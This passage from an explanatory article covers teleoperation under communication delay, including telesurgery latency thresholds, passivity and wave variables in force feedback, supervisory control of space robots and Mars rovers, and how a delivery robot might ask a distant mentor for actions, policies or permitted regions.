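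In robotic surgery, *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* found that operators first noticed their right hand becoming harder to control at a delay of 150 milliseconds. At 200 and 300 milliseconds, many began to alternate between moving and waiting. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* puts the threshold for tracing a path at 1.5 to 2 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds, people stayed accurate by pausing, but their accuracy fell when the researchers made them keep pace. The threshold therefore depends on the task and on whether the operator may stop. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask whether current clinical claims about tolerable delay are too optimistic.

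A predictive display can help by showing the operator a simulated robot that responds immediately. In a surgical training task with a delay of 900 milliseconds, the display tested in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* cut completion time by 13.6%, to 242 seconds. That was still longer than the 202 seconds people needed with a 600-millisecond delay and no display.

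### Why force feedback becomes unstable

Some remote arms let the operator feel what the arm touches. In the simplest design, motors pull the operator's joystick and the remote arm towards each other's position, as if a spring and a damper connected them. If the arm meets a wall, the joystick pushes back against the operator's hand.

With a delay, this imaginary spring can generate energy. Suppose the operator pushes the arm against a wall over a link with a one-second round trip. The joystick keeps moving freely for up to a second, until the resistance arrives and pushes it back. The arm follows that backward motion and leaves the wall, just as the operator starts to push forward again. Each end calculates the spring's force from an old position of the other, so the swings can grow. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, trace the instability to the communication link,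 which can give out more energy than it takes in.

A system is passive if it can't do that, and connecting passive systems to each other keeps the whole stable. One way to make the link passive is to add damping, which resists all movement. For constant delays $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ in the two directions and a spring of stiffness $K$, the damping $B_d$ has to satisfy

$$B_d>\frac{\tau_1+\tau_2}{2}\,K$$

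With a fairly soft spring of 200 newtons per metre and a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds, a joystick moving at 0.2 metres per second meets 6 newtons of drag. At the Moon's round-trip delay of 2.6 seconds, the drag is 52 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

Wave variables avoid tying the damping to the delay. Instead of sending velocity $\dot x$ and force $F$ separately, each end sends a mixture of the two:

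$$u=\frac{b\dot x+F}{\sqrt{2b}},\qquad v=\frac{b\dot x-F}{\sqrt{2b}}$$

The wave $u$ travels to the arm and $v$ travels back, and the power flowing towards the arm, $F\dot x$, equals $\tfrac12u^2-\tfrac12v^2$. Energy that enters the link as a wave leaves it later as the same wave. If the delay is $\tau$ each way, the link holds

$$\int_{t-\tau}^{t}\tfrac12\left(u(s)^2+v(s)^2\right)ds$$

at time $t$, where each wave is measured at the end that sends it. This amount is never negative, so the link can't return more energy than it has received, however long the delay.

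The operator gives up some realism in exchange. Raising $b$ transmits contact forces more strongly but makes the arm feel heavier, and lowering it does the reverse. Delay also makes hard surfaces feel softer. Even so, *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling* (Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues, 2004) reports stable force feedback from a satellite's arm under a round-trip delay of about seven seconds. Operators used it to trace a slope and put a peg in a hole.

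Passivity prevents the link from destabilizing the arm, but it doesn't ensure that an old command is still appropriate. If someone has moved the peg since the command was sent, a stable arm will still reach for the peg's old position.

### Sending goals instead of movements

Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967. The person sends goals and limits, and a computer beside the machine runs the fast loop of sensing and correcting. The delay then applies once to each goal instead of once to each small correction. Niemeyer and colleagues compare supervisory control to managing staff, who receive general directions and report back in summary.

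McCandlish (1966) had already tested an early form of the idea in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. People used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to lift a block and place it in a narrow hole. Under direct control, three operators averaged about 85 seconds without delay and about 260 seconds with a 12.8-second delay. By the formula above, the increase corresponds to roughly a dozen waits.

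McCandlish then gave two operators three automatic routines, which used simulated touch sensors to pick up the block, find the hole, and lower and release the block.

| Delay | Operator | Time, direct control | Time, with routines | Commands, direct control | Commands, with routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | 90 s | 140 s | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| None | Second | 91 s | 129 s | 22.0 | 17.1 |
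| 12.8 s | First | 210 s | 207 s | 30.3 | 20.5 |
| 12.8 s | Second | 230 s | 286 s | 24.2 | 16.4 |

At the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third, and both operators found the task much easier. But the routines didn't make the work faster or significantly reduce errors. At first the operators thought they only had to press switches, although they still had to judge distances and times. The experiment supports supervisory control as a way to save the supervisor's attention, which matters when the mentor is scarce, but not as a way to prevent mistakes. Hill and Bliss later compared three levels of automation in *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback* and reported an advantage both with and without delay.

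A supervisor who sends a whole task at once has to check it beforehand. ROTEX, a robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip communication delay of six to seven seconds. Its operators rehearsed and adjusted each task in a simulation without the delay, then sent it to the robot, which carried it out using its own sensors. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, this works only if the sensors provide enough information about the real surroundings.

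### A rover on Mars

A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. Suppose it takes 20, and an operator wants to drive a rover 100 metres, waiting for a picture after each metre. The waits alone would last about 67 hours. But a rover isn't always in contact with Earth, and its team usually sends one plan per Martian day. At one metre per plan, the trip would take over three months.

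The team therefore sends goals. A typical cycle goes like this:

1. At the end of its working day, the rover sends pictures and measurements to Earth.
2. The team chooses a destination, marks places the rover must avoid, and sets limits, for example on how far it may tilt.
3. The team checks the plan and sends it in time for the rover's next morning.
4. When it drives itself, the rover photographs the ground ahead with pairs of cameras, works out where the rocks and steep slopes are, and picks a clear path towards the destination.
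5. If it finds no safe path or exceeds a limit, it stops and waits for the next plan.

The rover makes urgent decisions itself and leaves the ones that can wait a day to its mentors. This works because a parked rover is usually safe and yesterday's pictures are still a good guide, since Martian rocks don't move.

The checks cover only dangers that engineers anticipated and the rover can detect. In 2009 the rover Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand, and its team never freed it. Stopping kept the rover from sinking deeper but couldn't undo the drive that had trapped it.

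A spacecraft cannot pause its landing to wait for instructions. When the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, its descent took about seven minutes, and a signal needed about 11 minutes to reach Earth. The engineers therefore had to supply the whole policy in advance, including what the spacecraft should do if its first choice of landing spot looked dangerous.

### What to ask a distant mentor

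The delivery robot can likewise ask for a rule instead of a single action. At the tram line, "cross whenever the gap is at least eight seconds" is still right when it arrives late, though "cross" may not be. The robot could ask for a single action for the gap it predicts, but that is enough only if the prediction is good. If each feature of the robot's state may drift by up to five times the familiarity distance $\varepsilon$ in either direction, a list of single actions would need about ten entries to cover the possible states for one feature and 1,000 for three.

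| What the robot asks for | Example of an answer | What the robot still decides | What the mentor must foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | "Cross." | Nothing | The situation when the answer arrives |
| A policy | "Cross if the gap is at least eight seconds." | Which case it is in | Every situation the rule covers |
| A permitted region | "Go anywhere on this pavement at walking pace until three o'clock." | Every movement inside the region | Every danger that could arise there before three, and whether the robot can always stop before the edge |

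Asking a mentor for a policy misses some of what they know, because people can't always state the rules they follow. A permitted region is often easier to give, since an operator can draw it on a map. Remote-control engineers already use virtual fixtures, which are software barriers that keep a robot arm inside a chosen area. A safety filter could enforce such a region for the delivery robot.

If the robot may have only one question open at a time and has to keep moving, each permission must last at least $D$ steps, the time it takes to get the next one. The mentor's information is already $D$ steps old when the answer arrives, so it is at least $2D$ steps old when the permission expires. With a five-second delay, that is at least ten seconds, in which a pedestrian moving at two metres per second can cover 20 metres. An operator therefore can't promise that a street will stay empty. They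 can permit the robot to continue while its own sensors show nobody nearby, but that permission is only as reliable as the sensors.

The robot could wait much less if each answer applied to a wider range of states, according to an unpublished extension of the safety proof. In a million-step run with three-dimensional states and a delay of 50 steps, waiting for urgent answers could take longer than the run itself if each answer covers a distance of 0.032. If each answer covered a distance of 0.1, about 1,000 urgent questions would be enough, and the robot would wait for 5% of the run.

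How this affects safety depends on how well the mentor can judge a larger region. If the chance of overlooking a danger grows in proportion to the region's volume, using fewer, larger regions doesn't change the expected number of overlooked dangers. If a larger region also makes the mentor less careful, that number rises. McCandlish saw some signs of this carelessness in operators who used the automatic routines.

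Plaut and colleagues' proof assumes that each answer is the action the mentor would take in that state. A mentor who permits a policy or a region is only predicting what they would approve. An operator might permit a whole pavement from a map but would forbid one stretch if they saw an open manhole there. If the robot falls in, the loss counts towards its regret, because the mentor would have steered around the hole. A permission should therefore have an expiry time and a list of observations that end it early. When the permission ends, the robot has to stop and ask again, so the permitted region should contain only places where it can stop safely.
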